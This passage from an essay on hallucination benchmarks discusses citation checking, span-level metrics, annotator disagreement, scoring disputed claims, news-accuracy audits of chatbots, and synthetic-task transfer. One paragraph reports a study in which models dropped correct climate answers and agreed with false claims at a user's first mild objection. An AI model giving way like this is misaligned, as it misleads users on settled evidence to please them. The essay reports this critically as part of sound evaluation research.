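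Outside programming, a model extracts claims that come with a citation. The judge, GPT-5-mini, searches the web in up to five rounds and can read full pages and PDFs. It checks whether the source exists and matches the details given, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, the model being tested correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but described the test as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time.

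In the legal questions, a wrong year in an otherwise correct citation fails the first check, and a description that the source only partly supports fails the second. The test therefore counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, but it doesn't count a false claim with no citation. Fan and colleagues define hallucination much as Bang and colleagues do, based on what the model learned or was given, and they treat a citation as evidence of where a claim came from. But a model can learn a fact from one paper and attribute it to another. The test measures how faithful a model is to the sources it names, which is useful to a lawyer who relies on them, but it doesn't show whether the model invented the claim.

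To validate the judge, two postgraduates spent around 10 hours labelling just over 120 claims from 10 answers to research questions. The table gives the percentage of claims on which each pair of labels agreed. It compares the automatic judges' labels with those the two postgraduates settled on.

| Comparison | Source exists and matches | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 93.5 | 92.5 |
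| HalluHard's judge with the annotators | 97.0 | 87.9 |
| An OpenAI model with web search | 98.0 | 84.9 |
| SAFE | 94.0 | 81.8 |

HalluHard's judge did best on the harder check, but the check had so few claims that its lead over the OpenAI model was only three or four claims. The judge also disagreed with the annotators on about one claim in eight, so small differences between models aren't meaningful.

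When the test came out in February 2026, the lowest average hallucination rate was 30.2%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search. Without search, its rate was 60.0%. GPT-5.2 with thinking had rates of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. These averages mix two units. The programming questions have no citations, so Fan and colleagues count a whole response as hallucinated if it contains a single invented package, function or argument. In the other domains they count claims, sampling five from each answer to 100 of the opening questions and their follow-ups. The two units can give very different rates for long answers. If each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about half of responses with 35 claims will contain an error.

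The results for research questions show what search fixed. The middle column of the table below is the total minus the share of claims whose source failed the first check.

| Model | Source missing or misdescribed (%) | Source sound but doesn't support the claim (%) | All hallucinated claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1 | 47.2 | 75.3 |
| The same, with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 52.6 |
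| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 84.0 |
| The same, with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 29.6 |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models. It also halved Opus's citations of real sources that don't support the claim, but hardly changed GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDFs from search results, that GPT cited more research papers, and that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. Part of Opus's advantage may therefore come from citing sources that were easier to read.

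These rates are far higher than those on earlier tests of long answers. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of about 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, the prompt set SAFE was built for, whereas GPT-5 with thinking had a rate of 64.8% on HalluHard. HalluHard's questions draw on much more obscure material than LongFact's, which cover topics that are well documented online. HalluHard also requires the cited source to support the claim, while SAFE accepts support from any search result.

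Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real but little-known ones. Models abstained more often on the invented items and made up answers more often about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has learned a little about an obscure painting, enough to encourage a guess. If so, a low hallucination rate on invented names, such as those in HalluLens, may make a model look better at handling obscure facts than it is.

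### Where an error begins and ends

In some tests, a detector must mark the exact words that are wrong. Two annotators might agree about the mistake in the Curie paragraph but mark different words, one choosing "1910" and the other "in 1910".

Mu-SHROOM, a test set of this kind, keeps each annotator's marks separate. Belikova and Rykov analysed its 154 English texts, each with about 11 sets of marks. They found 6,280 pairs of annotations that differed. In 1,403 of these pairs (22.3%), one annotator's marks lay inside the other's and formed the same number of separate stretches.

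They then treated each annotator in turn as a detector and compared that person's marks with two references built from the others' marks. The majority reference contains the characters that more than half of the others marked, and the union reference contains those that at least one of them marked. The table gives the average scores and my calculations for the example.

| Measure | Marks "1910", reference "in 1910" | Marks "in 1910", reference "1910" | Annotators against the majority | Annotators against the union |
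|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact span F1 | 0 | 0 | 0.288 | 0.071 |
| Character F1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.653 | 0.568 |
| Character IoU | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.561 | 0.462 |
| DetEval-1D | 0 | 1 | 0.574 | 0.239 |
| Span Coverage F1 | 1 | 0 | 0.410 | 0.750 |

Exact span F1 treats only one boundary as correct for each error, so it gives no credit for a near miss. Character F1 and character IoU give partial credit for overlap. IoU divides the number of characters both sides marked by the number either side marked, which here is 4/7. Neither measure distinguishes a mark that is too short from one that is too long.

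DetEval-1D, adapted from a measure for finding text in images, does distinguish them. In the simplest case, a mark must cover at least 80% of the reference, and at least 40% of the mark must lie within the reference. The mark "in 1910" passes when the reference is "1910", but the mark "1910" fails when the reference is "in 1910" because it covers only 57% of it. CLEval-1D, adapted from the same field, gave results close to character F1.

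Belikova and Rykov propose Span Coverage F1, which is based on the opposite assumption to DetEval-1D. They assume that annotators often mark a wider region than the error itself, so the metric accepts any mark that lies entirely inside the reference. It rejects a mark that extends even one character outside.

The same human annotators score 0.071 or 0.750 against the union, depending on the measure. A detector that scored 0.07 on exact span F1 would have done about as well as a person, even though it would look useless. To interpret a detector's score, readers need to know how annotators score on the same measure and reference.

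The union favors Span Coverage F1 because more marks fit inside a wider reference. The measure is also easy to exploit. Belikova and Rykov got a perfect score by marking a single character inside each reference span, which covered 3.1% of the reference text on average and gave a character IoU of 0.031. They recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 with character F1 or IoU when it matters how much of an error a detector has found.

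## Claims whose truth is ambiguous, contested or unknown

For some claims, careful people can't agree on whether there is an error, and more checking may not help them. In simpler cases, annotators disagree only about where an error begins. One might mark "1910" and another "in 1910", but both know that the date given for Marie Curie's chemistry prize is wrong. Researchers still have to label the disputed claims or leave them out, and their choice affects a model's score.

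### Why a label may be missing

The gap can lie in the language of a claim, in the evidence about it, or in the world.

| Reason | Example | Where the gap lies |
|---|---|---|
| The question has several readings | "Do I need ID to vote?", asked in the UK | Language |
| A word is vague | An attraction 10 km away is "close" | Language |
| The fact changes with time | Keir Starmer is the UK prime minister | Language (no date), or evidence if the record is old |
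| Good sources conflict | Moderate drinking raises the overall risk of death | Evidence |
| The matter turns on values | A daily glass of wine is worth the risk | Perhaps the world |
| An answer exists but nobody knows it | Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died | Evidence |
| The event hasn't happened | Google will be in business in 2100 | World |

The voting question comes from Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity that put the same questions to chatbots every day. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), Full Fact reported that several chatbots gave one answer as if it applied across the UK, even where the rules differ between its four nations. Each reading of the question has a definite answer, so a question writer can remove the ambiguity by naming the nation and the election.

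Ambiguous questions are harder to handle when nobody notices the other reading. Full Fact also asked chatbots when England last won a major football trophy. The right answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the results. But if a user means the men's team, the answer is 1966.

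Reiter collects borderline cases from other researchers' work, and two of them are unclear for different reasons. In the first, a computer-written report said that the Milwaukee Bucks' "frontcourt" did most of the damage in a basketball game. Readers disagreed about whether this was a hallucination, because some take the word to cover three players and others two. Under either definition, anyone can check the claim against the match statistics. The second case is whether an attraction 10 km away is "close", which no statistic can settle. An annotator may know the distance to the metre and still hesitate, because the place may be close for a driver but not for a walker, and even for drivers there is no exact distance at which the word stops applying. If a test designer set a limit of 5 km, the test would measure whether the model had guessed the limit.

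Facts that change over time leave less doubt. For example, the UK had a definite prime minister on every day of 2026. The claim that Starmer is prime minister was true until Andy Burnham took over in July, and a dated answer key can record that.

People who agree on every mortality figure can still disagree about whether a daily glass of wine is worth the risk. Philosophers have long disputed whether value judgments like this can be true or false, so labeling them true or false in a test means assuming an answer to that dispute.

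Caesar had either an even or an odd number of hairs, but the evidence is gone, so waiting won't help us find out which. Waiting will help with the claim about Google, because the event that would make it true or false hasn't happened yet.

A single question can lack a clear answer for several reasons. "Is moderate drinking harmful?" is loosely worded, reviews of the evidence conflict, and the answer depends on a value judgement about whether a small risk counts as harm. More precise wording resolves only some of these problems.

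### Disagreement as error or as information

Most tests give each claim one label, which annotators reach by majority vote or discussion. A single label is well justified when annotators disagree because someone made a mistake. Some of Min and colleagues' annotators, for example, overlooked support for a claim because it was on a different Wikipedia page, and there is no reason to preserve that error as a legitimate opinion. Single labels also make scores easy to compute and compare.

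Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, call the ideal behind this practice a fallacy. They trace most of their seven "myths" about human annotation to that ideal. They propose replacing it with "crowd truth", in which many people annotate the same sentence and the spread of their answers represents the range of reasonable interpretations. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018) develops the method and argues that most datasets hide this spread, because they have too few annotators or combine the answers in ways that enforce a consensus.

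A majority-vote label can also depend on which annotators happen to be recruited. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would say that a document supports a claim. If a researcher recruits three annotators at random, the majority will say that it doesn't about 35% of the time.

In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested whether disagreement among human raters is just noise. They studied natural language inference, in which people judge whether a statement follows from a text, which is nearly the same as judging whether a document supports a claim. The disagreement very often persisted when they collected more ratings for the same pairs of texts and varied how much context the raters saw. They also found that the uncertainty of the best models of the time didn't resemble the disagreement among people. They argue that tests should require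 models to predict the full distribution of plausible human judgements.

Collecting more ratings alone can't separate the two explanations. If every rater makes a mistake one time in ten, a hundred raters will split about 90 to 10, and so will a thousand. But occasional mistakes can't easily explain a 60 to 40 split, and if raters disagreed only because they lacked background, more context should have led them to agree. Disagreement that persists with more ratings and more context is therefore a good reason to think that many of these pairs have no single correct label.

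Aroyo and Welty go much further when they claim that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and "most closely related to agreement and consensus". Their examples are about interpreting sentences, where consensus is good evidence because the meaning of a word like "close" depends on how people use it. Consensus is much weaker evidence of who invented the light bulb. If most annotators believe that Edison did and don't check, their votes will turn a popular misconception into ground truth. Researchers can still use votes to decide how to read unclear language without accepting this theory of truth.

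Some recent datasets preserve disagreement between annotators. For *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 answers to questions about images, in four languages. Three annotators marked the hallucinated stretches in each answer, and the dataset records each person's marks and the share of annotators who marked each stretch. In one answer, which says that a black sheep is grazing, different parts of the text were marked by one, two or all three annotators.

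The annotators agreed most about answers that people had written with deliberate mistakes, and least about randomly chosen model answers. Mickus and colleagues see this as an advantage of human-written test data. It could equally mean that inserted errors are unusually clear, and that a test built from them leaves out the doubtful cases that models produce.

### A test with labels for doubtful cases

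*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) includes two kinds of doubt in its labels. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked unsupported parts of summaries by ten models. The final set has 660 summaries of 66 passages. Bao and colleagues chose passages for which automatic detectors had disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, so the hallucination rates are far higher than they would be on ordinary text.

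A hallucination is "unwanted" if it contradicts the passage, or if it adds something that is neither inferable from the passage nor true. It is "benign" if it is clearly absent from the passage but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so that a reader would accept or welcome it. For example, a summary says "Joe Biden" where the passage says "President Biden". The last label, "questionable", is for cases that people may classify differently. In one such case, a train is 2 hours 45 minutes late and the summary gives the delay as "almost 3 hours".

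In the train example, everyone knows how late the train was but not whether "almost" can cover 15 minutes. The wording in the Biden example is clear. Biden's first name is correct but absent from the passage, so someone has to decide whether the task allows additions. Maynez and colleagues faced the same decision in 2020 with summaries written by journalists.

"Benign" is still hard to apply. In one published example, a passage gives the number of cases confirmed in China and other countries by 22 February 2020, and the summary calls them cases of "the disease". Bao and colleagues label the summary "unwanted" because the passage doesn't mention a disease. But the cases were of COVID-19, so the addition is true and should be benign by their own definition. They do use "benign" for a summary that adds that *Finding Dory* is a film.

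Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.748 for the labels "consistent" and "unwanted" alone, and 0.58 when they sorted summaries into three groups: consistent or benign, questionable, and unwanted. These figures seem to describe the labels after a second round, in which annotators discussed their differences but could keep their original labels. In the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. They conclude that even experienced annotators miss hallucinations. Much of the early disagreement was therefore probably error, and the disagreement that remained after discussion is more likely to be informative.

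The treatment of doubtful cases also affects how models compare. The table gives the percentage of summaries with at least one hallucination of the kinds counted.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3 | 52.5 | 65.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.3 | 54.1 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2 | 62.3 | 83.6 |
| Phi-3-mini | 63.9 | 73.8 | 78.7 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet does about 15 points better than the much smaller Phi-3-mini when only unwanted hallucinations count, but 5 points worse when all hallucinations count. For 21% of Claude's summaries, the worst fault was a benign addition. Claude therefore suits a developer who wants helpful background in summaries, but might not suit one who needs strict summaries of contracts.

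GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo also swap places, but the margins are too small to mean much. The published rates are all multiples of 1/61, so they appear to be based on 61 summaries per model, not 66. On that count, GPT-4o leads by three summaries in the left-hand column, and GPT-3.5 Turbo leads by two in the right-hand column.

### Five ways to mark one claim

Two official US reports disagree on whether moderate drinking raises the overall risk of death. A model that asserts that it does scores 1 or 0 under an ordinary answer key, depending on which report the examiner trusts.

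Researchers have at least five alternatives. The table applies them to three invented answers, each with the probability that the model assigns to the claim. Suppose ten annotators have read both reports, and three label the claim true, two false and five undetermined.

| Method | "Yes, it does" (90%) | "Two official reviews disagree" (40%) | "I don't know" (50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the claim | No mark | No mark | No mark |
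| Add an "undetermined" label | 0 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Keep the votes | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 |
| Score the probability, if the claim proves true | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Score the probability, if the claim proves false | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Score fidelity to the evidence | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Dropping the claim takes little work and is sensible if the question was badly written. But the flat "yes" then carries no penalty, and the test can't detect overconfidence about disputed matters. Removing disputed questions can also raise scores, as it did in Haas and colleagues' audit of SimpleQA.

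An "undetermined" label lets the examiner mark overconfident answers wrong, but the examiner has to decide how much disagreement justifies the label. Some people dispute that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change, and if any dispute were enough, a model would be rewarded for giving their view the same weight as the evidence. The examiner also has to decide whether "I don't know" matches the label. Strictly, it doesn't, because "undetermined" describes the evidence and "I don't know" describes the model, which may never have encountered that evidence. If the examiner accepts it anyway, a model can earn full marks on disputed claims without knowing anything about them.

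Under the voting method in the table, an answer's score is the share of annotators whose label matches it. No answer can score above 0.5 on this claim, so adding disputed claims lowers the highest possible overall score. The method also needs many annotators, since three people can produce only four shares for a label (0, a third, two-thirds and 1). The result depends on whom the researcher recruits, because ten epidemiologists would probably vote differently from ten passers-by.

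Judging claims about alcohol by their fidelity to the evidence means asking what the reviews found instead of what alcohol does. People can check the answer to that question even while the original one stays open. However, someone has to write an accurate statement of the evidence, keep it up to date, and set a conflict policy that determines which reviews count. A model also gets credit for repeating an authority that may later turn out to be wrong.

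The method works best when an authority rates its confidence in its own conclusions, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does. University College London and UNESCO, the United Nations' scientific and cultural organisation, tested 33 models on climate questions in 2026. According to the Russian news report *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), some questions were about how confidently climate scientists support various IPCC conclusions. The leading models answered about 78% of these correctly and the smallest open models 47%. Leading and large open models usually scored about 90% on the study's other tests of climate knowledge, so a model can evidently be accurate about what scientists have concluded but less accurate about how sure they are.

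Fidelity seems the best of the five for claims on which good evidence conflicts. It does nothing for "close", where the evidence is complete.

### Why probabilities need an outcome

The probability marks in the table come from a version of the Brier score, a standard rule for judging forecasts:

$$\text{mark} = 1 - (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gives the claim, and $o$ is 1 if the claim proves true and 0 if it proves false. The rule rewards honesty. If a model thinks the chance of the claim being true is $q$, its expected mark is

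$$1 - \left[q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2\right]$$

This is highest when $p = q$, so the model can't gain by exaggerating or understating its confidence.

The model can work this out before anyone knows the outcome, but the examiner can't give a mark without $o$, which determines whether the confident "yes" gets 0.99 or 0.19. Looking at many claims together doesn't avoid the problem, because the examiner still has to count how many came true.

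If the examiner uses the annotators' votes in place of the outcome, the score measures how well the model predicts annotators. When three in ten call the claim true and the examiner sets $o$ to 0.3, the best answer is 30%, regardless of how alcohol actually affects people. Consistency checks can find some errors without an outcome, but a model can pass every such check and still be wrong about the world. For example, if a model gives a claim 70% and its negation 60%, at least one of those probabilities must be wrong.

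Stated probabilities therefore help only with claims whose truth will eventually become known. Someone can score the forecast about Google in 2100. Better studies may settle the question about alcohol, though nobody knows when. Nobody will ever find out the answer about Caesar's hairs, and no future event will settle whether the attraction is "close". A designer could instead ask whether most visitors would call the attraction close, which a survey could answer, but this is a different claim.

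### Recent tests on changing facts and disputed evidence

For its first benchmark report, Full Fact put 22 questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. Its staff wrote benchmark answers, annotated the chatbots' repeated responses by hand, and gave separate scores for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes giving balanced information on democratically important questions. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions, but some answers presented old information as current.

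TRT Haber gives several examples. On 15 September, DeepSeek's answer was that Starmer was still prime minister. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the weekly support payment for asylum seekers, although it had changed to £9.95 in June 2025. Several chatbots gave the correct year for England's last football trophy, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others.

A daily test can find this last kind of error without an answer key, because the trophy count didn't change and the two answers can't both be right if the question is read the same way. But when a prime minister leaves office, a good model has to change its answer, so the tester needs a dated answer key to tell a correct change from an error.

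On 4 August, Gemini reported that 12,210 migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of the year. Full Fact worked out that this was the total up to 1 August (14,526) minus the arrivals in July (2,316). The subtraction is correct, but the result includes arrivals on 1 August. A checker who looked only for official numbers and correct arithmetic would have accepted the figure.

Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate how often chatbots are wrong. The report is more useful as a record of failures, with the questions and benchmark answers published so that others can dispute them. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* reports that chatbots made dozens of major errors in the organisation's earlier trial on false claims.

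Chatbots also named former office-holders as current in a BBC study, in which journalists rated answers about the news on criteria that included accuracy and impartiality. Tech.co's *Study* reports that ChatGPT still named Rishi Sunak as prime minister and Copilot still named Nicola Sturgeon as Scotland's first minister. The journalists found significant issues in 51% of all answers, and factual errors in 19% of the answers that cited BBC content. The European Broadcasting Union repeated the exercise with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) concludes that the assistants routinely misrepresent news in every language and territory tested.

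The gap is wider in a study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Most of the failures therefore depend on standards of fairness and sourcing that reasonable people could set differently. Forum AI's own models marked the answers. The company's *Introducing NewsBench* explains that it adjusted these models until they agreed with a consensus of experts 86% of the time. If it measured agreement on the answers it used for the adjustments, the figure for new answers would probably be lower. A consensus also leaves out any disagreement among the experts, which matters most on questions of bias.

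In the UNESCO study, the user was one of the conflicting sources. Researchers had 15 models assess common false claims about the climate, then disputed the correct answers. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points, and that in eight out of ten cases where a model switched to a wrong answer, it did so at the first mild objection. The objections added pressure and counterarguments but did not change the scientific record, so a test of fidelity to the evidence would correctly count these reversals as errors. It is reasonable for a model to become less certain when it meets a good argument, but not to give way because a user says "I don't think that's right".

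The strongest models correctly judged whether new evidence supported or contradicted an established claim only 71% to 77% of the time. Their accuracy was 33.8% on questions about the combined effects of two climate policies. The answers to these policy questions came from En-ROADS, a climate simulator built by Climate Interactive and MIT Sloan. A program can grade responses against these answers exactly, but the answers are projections of a future that nobody has observed.

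## Whether results from synthetic tasks carry over to natural text

A program can mark thousands of answers about chess positions or invented people, but hardly anyone needs a chatbot to answer such questions. Researchers ask them because they hope to learn how chatbots handle news summaries, medical notes and the questions people really ask. How reasonable that hope is depends on which results they want to carry over.

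| Finding in a synthetic task | Inference about natural text |
|---|---|
| Error rate: a model gets 5% of the questions wrong | It also gets about 5% of users' questions wrong |
| Ranking: model A makes fewer errors than model B | A makes fewer errors for users too |
| Remedy: a new instruction halves the errors | The instruction also reduces errors in meeting summaries |
| Explanation: outdated entries in a record cause errors | Outdated entries cause errors in real records |
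| Detector: a method catches 90% of the errors | It catches most of the errors in real summaries |

One of these inferences can be right when another is wrong. For instance, an instruction might reduce errors in both the synthetic task and natural text, even if the error rate in the synthetic task is ten times the rate in natural text.

### The argument for transfer

The argument that a synthetic result carries over has four premises:

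1. The same model answers in both settings.
2. The same causes produce its errors in both settings.
3. The synthetic score rises and falls with those causes.
4. The labels in both settings measure the same thing.

If all four are true, a model that improves on the synthetic task should also improve on natural text. But its error rate can still differ, because the two settings may contain different mixtures of questions. If $w_k$ is the share of questions of kind $k$, and $e_k$ is the model's error rate on that kind, its overall error rate is

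$$r = \sum_k w_k e_k$$

In this invented example, each model has the same error rate on each kind of question in both settings.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on look-ups | 2% | 4% |
| Wrong on inferences | 30% | 20% |
| Overall, if half of the questions are look-ups (synthetic test) | 16% | 12% |
| Overall, if 95% of the questions are look-ups (users) | 3.4% | 4.8% |

B has the lower error rate on the synthetic test, but A makes fewer errors for users. A researcher who knew what users ask could correct for this by reweighting the test questions. But designers of synthetic tests usually have other aims. Liu and colleagues suggest using automatic labels to search for settings in which models hallucinate more, so that a test stays difficult. The error rate on such a test depends partly on how hard its designers searched for those settings.

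Carrying results over from synthetic tasks to natural text depends on premises that are not equally secure. One is that the same model answers in both settings. This is true when researchers ask a commercial chatbot gridworld questions, but not when they train small models from scratch on lists of facts, as Hron and colleagues did. Researchers therefore have to check findings from those small models on the models people use. Inserted errors don't meet the premise either, because the model being tested didn't make them.

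It is harder to show that the causes are the same. GPT-5.5 almost never failed uncertainty questions in the gridworld but got 23% of them wrong in the terminal, so error rates on one kind of question can differ greatly even between two controlled settings. A 2023 experiment tests the remaining premises more directly.

### Training on a list of names

Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, tried to reduce hallucination on real tasks by training a model on a synthetic one. Training against hallucination requires checking every output, which is slow and expensive for summaries. To catch an invented term such as "fixed liability response" in a meeting summary, a simple program would have to recognise that the term needs checking and then work out that it is made up. Their method, SynTra, therefore uses a synthetic task whose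 outputs a program can check immediately.

In this task, a model receives a list of random names and has to give, for example, the first five whose first name begins with E. Any name that isn't on the list is a hallucination. The two models, Orca and Vicuna (13 billion parameters each), gave exactly the right answer less than 1% of the time and kept to names on the list less than 17% of the time. Jones and colleagues wanted frequent errors, so that the model would have something to learn from.

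Jones and colleagues had first tried asking models to reverse the words of a sentence or to alternate the words of two sentences. The models did badly, but the researchers dropped both tasks because the outputs didn't match their intuitive idea of hallucination. So part of their evidence that the names task shares a cause with real hallucinations was that its outputs resembled them. They write that the mechanisms "likely" overlap, and that they don't know which properties of a synthetic task reduce hallucination elsewhere.

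They compared two ways of training. The first adjusts all of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in its original training. The second leaves the weights alone and changes the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's prompt. It adds a string of numbers where words would normally go, and training adjusts only those numbers. In both cases, they also used 50,000 reference prompts on which the model had to keep giving its original answers. Training minimised

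$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{names}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{ref}}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. Here $\ell_{\text{names}}$ falls as the model gives the correct list a higher probability, and $\ell_{\text{ref}}$ measures how far its answers to the reference prompts have drifted.

They then tested the models on 1,000 search queries with ten retrieved passages each, 852 questions about meeting transcripts, and 207 doctor-patient conversations that the models had to turn into clinical reports. GPT-4 judged the outputs, and any that it didn't find fully supported counted as hallucinations. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated outputs.

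| Model and training | Search | Meetings | Clinical reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, original | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| Orca, system message | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
| Orca, all weights | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Vicuna, original | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna, system message | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |
| Vicuna, all weights | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |

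Tuning the system message lowered Orca's average hallucination rate by 7.5 points, but more than four-fifths of that drop came from the clinical reports. The drops of 1.7 points on search and 2.3 on meetings are only slightly larger than their standard errors, so they could easily be due to chance. Vicuna improved less, and its rate on meetings rose by 1.9 points. Only the version of SynTra that tuned all the weights reduced hallucination in Vicuna's meeting summaries, although Jones and colleagues state that SynTra reduced it for every model and task.

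Tuning all the weights worked better on the names task than the other training method did, but it raised Orca's hallucination rate on search and meetings by far more than chance would explain. A developer who chose between the methods by their synthetic scores would have picked the one that made Orca worse on those two tasks. For Orca, then, the synthetic score did not reliably track the causes of real errors, even though a remedy learned from the same task helped it write clinical reports.

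Jones and colleagues suspect that the models also learned accidental features of the names task. Correct answers in that task never contain a line break, so a model can learn to avoid line breaks, and on a real task it may write "The items are:" and stop. They included the reference prompts to prevent this. When they tuned all of Vicuna's weights on the names task alone, its average hallucination rate rose to 58.2%, and its clinical reports lost 99% of the terms that had matched the conversation.

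Imperfect labels also make it harder to tell whether results carry over. To check GPT-4's judgments, Jones and colleagues counted the terms in each clinical report that didn't appear in the conversation. Tuning Orca's system message cut these unsupported terms from 9.9 to 8.0 per report but barely reduced the supported ones (17.2 to 16.9), so the model wasn't just writing less. Tuning all of Orca's weights cut the unsupported terms further, to 6.3, but the hallucination rate as judged by GPT-4 stayed at 47.0%. Both measures could be right, because a report that goes from ten unsupported terms to six still contains an error. The count was crude, though, since the program that found the terms could extract "rib" from "prescribe".

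This is encouraging but limited evidence that a remedy can carry over. All three real tasks supplied the necessary information in the prompt, so the experiment tested faithfulness to the prompt, not recall of facts. Jones and colleagues also chose their training settings partly on separate data from the search task, so the names weren't quite the only influence. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses a related method that combines synthetic tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, but nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment on current models.

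### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic test data

Detectors raise a different problem, because the errors used to train or test them may not be errors a model makes in normal use. Belikova and Rykov place a semi-natural class between natural and synthetic test data.

| Class | How the errors arise | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Models make them while doing the intended task | RAGTruth, SHROOM | The tester can't control how many or what kind |
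| Semi-natural | Models make them under conditions chosen to cause errors | PsiloQA, HaluEval-Wild | The chosen conditions produce too many errors of one kind |
| Synthetic | Someone creates the errors or the misleading evidence | HADES, HaluEval | The errors may carry traces of how they were made |

The names task would be semi-natural by the wording of these definitions, because the models make the errors themselves in conditions that someone has set up.

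PsiloQA falls between synthetic and natural data because the models made the errors themselves, but under conditions meant to provoke them. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write questions and answers from Wikipedia passages in 14 languages. They then put the questions to 24 other models without the passages, so the models had to rely on memory. GPT-4o compared each reply with the passage and the answer it had written, and marked the words that disagreed. About four-fifths of the replies contained an error, but that rate reflects the missing passages more than how often these models err in normal use.

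The labels are fairly good. On 100 English replies, the marks made by three people overlapped by 77% on average (measured by IoU), and GPT-4o's marks overlapped with their combined marks by 71%. The replies are real model outputs, but the filters removed refusals, incomplete questions and subjective questions, for which inconsistency is hard to define. Many of the doubtful cases that occur in ordinary use are therefore missing.

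Researchers don't apply these classes consistently. Rykov and colleagues call PsiloQA "natural" in a table and "synthetic" in a section heading. Belikova and Rykov, who both worked on PsiloQA, call it semi-natural in a later paper. Both papers list FAVA-Bench as synthetic, but other researchers use FAVA as a source of natural errors. One likely reason is that models inserted the errors in FAVA's training data, while people annotated its test set. Whether a detector "works on natural hallucinations" may therefore depend on whose classification the reader accepts.

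### Detectors trained on errors that someone planted

*On A Scale From 1 to 5* (2024) acknowledges that errors from real use are more valuable than planted ones, but notes that a well-built system produces few of them, especially early in development, which gives developers a practical reason to plant errors. It argues that conclusions from planted errors can still generalise, because real-world data is noisier than academic data and because some planted errors are subtle enough to imitate real ones. Both points may be true, but the conclusions still need to be tested on errors that models made unprompted.

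In an early test of this kind, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, to find hallucinations in three tasks with a source text. They used both sampled model outputs and reference texts that people had edited to add mistakes. On data like their training data, the probes did better than an expert annotator at deciding whether a response contained a hallucination. But the probes generalised poorly from edited mistakes to sampled ones, and from one task to another.

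A probe trained on planted mistakes may fail to detect a model's own mistakes. The model may assign a low probability to a planted mistake, whereas its own mistakes were probable enough for it to generate. The probe could therefore learn to detect low probability, which would be absent when the model makes its own mistake.

Rykov, Shishkina and colleagues (2024) report other difficulties in *SmurfCat at SemEval-2024 Task 6*. They entered SHROOM, a competition to detect hallucinations in definitions, translations and paraphrases. The organisers supplied labelled model outputs for evaluation but no labels for the main training set, so the team generated its own examples. One of its generators often produced correct text when asked for a hallucination, and hallucinated when asked for correct text. More than 9,000 of its definitions began with "any" or "anything". GPT-4's correct paraphrases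 were too easy for a detector to learn much from. Each of these faults could lead a detector to learn patterns unrelated to natural hallucinations.

The team filtered out many of the faulty examples, but the benefit was still uneven. After training on a mix that included the generated data, one detector's accuracy rose from 76% to 80% on one of the competition's two tracks and fell from 78% to 77% on the other. Another detector's average accuracy fell from 78.5% to 75.5% when the team added the generated data, but rose to 79.5% when the team instead added human-labelled pairs of sentences that share many words but may differ in meaning.

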